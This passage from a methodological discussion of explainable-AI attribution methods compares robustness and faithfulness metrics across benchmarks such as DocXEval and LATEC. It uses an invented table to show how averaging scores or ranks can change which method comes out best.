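Two further evaluations suggest that methods can score similarly on robustness even when they differ in faithfulness. *Finding the right XAI method*, the climate study, used networks that predict the decade from a map of yearly temperatures and scored each method relative to a random explanation. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input did well on both robustness and faithfulness. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and related methods were about as robust but less faithful.

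*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) evaluated 13 attribution methods with 17 metrics, across three tasks, eight datasets and four models that read documents using text, layout and images. Only a few methods did consistently well on faithfulness, robustness and the other criteria, and Occlusion was the most faithful overall. In LATEC's image results, Occlusion ranked 15th of 17 methods on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and 14th on Max-Sensitivity. The two benchmarks use different data, but a user who rejected Occlusion because of its low robustness rankings on images might discard the most faithful method for documents.

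Saifullah and colleagues found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness metrics, but judged two, Monotonicity and a version of Infidelity, unreliable. They also sum importance values within each word or image patch before scoring, so that fine-grained and coarse methods are compared on the same units. For a robustness metric, this summing would hide any shift in importance within a word or patch. That is reasonable if users only see importance by word or patch, but the scores would not be comparable with pixel-level ones.

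### How the averaging method can choose the winner

When metrics disagree, researchers often combine them into one overall result. In this invented example, lower scores are better and each rank is in brackets:

| Attribution method | Max-Sensitivity | Local Lipschitz Estimate | Relative Input Stability | Average score | Average rank | Average rank without Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
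| A | 0.2 (1) | 2 (1) | 30 (3) | 10.73 | **1.67** | 2.00 |
| B | 0.3 (2) | 5 (3) | 10 (1) | 5.10 | 2.00 | **1.50** |
| C | 0.4 (3) | 3 (2) | 11 (2) | **4.80** | 2.33 | 2.50 |

C has the best average score, although it does not come first on any metric and has the worst average rank. Relative Input Stability has by far the largest scores, so it dominates the average. Max-Sensitivity has so little influence that multiplying all its scores by three would not change the winner.

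Averaging ranks removes the units, and A wins. But A's lead depends on its ranking first on two closely related metrics. If the researcher leaves out the Local Lipschitz Estimate, B wins, and if they leave out Max-Sensitivity instead, all three tie. Ranks also discard the size of each gap, so on Relative Input Stability, B's lead over C (10 to 11) counts as much as C's lead over A (11 to 30).

Klein and colleagues rank the methods separately on each metric, using typical scores across datasets and models, and then report the mean rank, the median rank and the spread. This avoids adding up incompatible units and makes disagreement between metrics visible. However, the mean weights every metric equally, so the three nearly identical relative stability scores account for half of the weight given to robustness.

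Weighting each group of related metrics equally changes the ranking of methods on images. Each method's new average rank is the mean of three numbers: its average rank on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity, its average rank on the three relative stability metrics, and its Continuity rank. Expected Gradients stays first, with an average rank of 5.0 instead of 4.2. Grad-CAM rises from joint third to second with 5.7, and the gradient drops from second to third with 6.5. Raw attention falls from joint third to eighth.

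Giving each group an equal vote is also a choice, and a user may have good reasons to weight the groups differently. Someone who needs to limit the largest change in an explanation could use Max-Sensitivity alone, which would rank Integrated Gradients first. Someone who cares how heatmaps respond when an object moves could give Continuity more weight, which would favour Grad-CAM.
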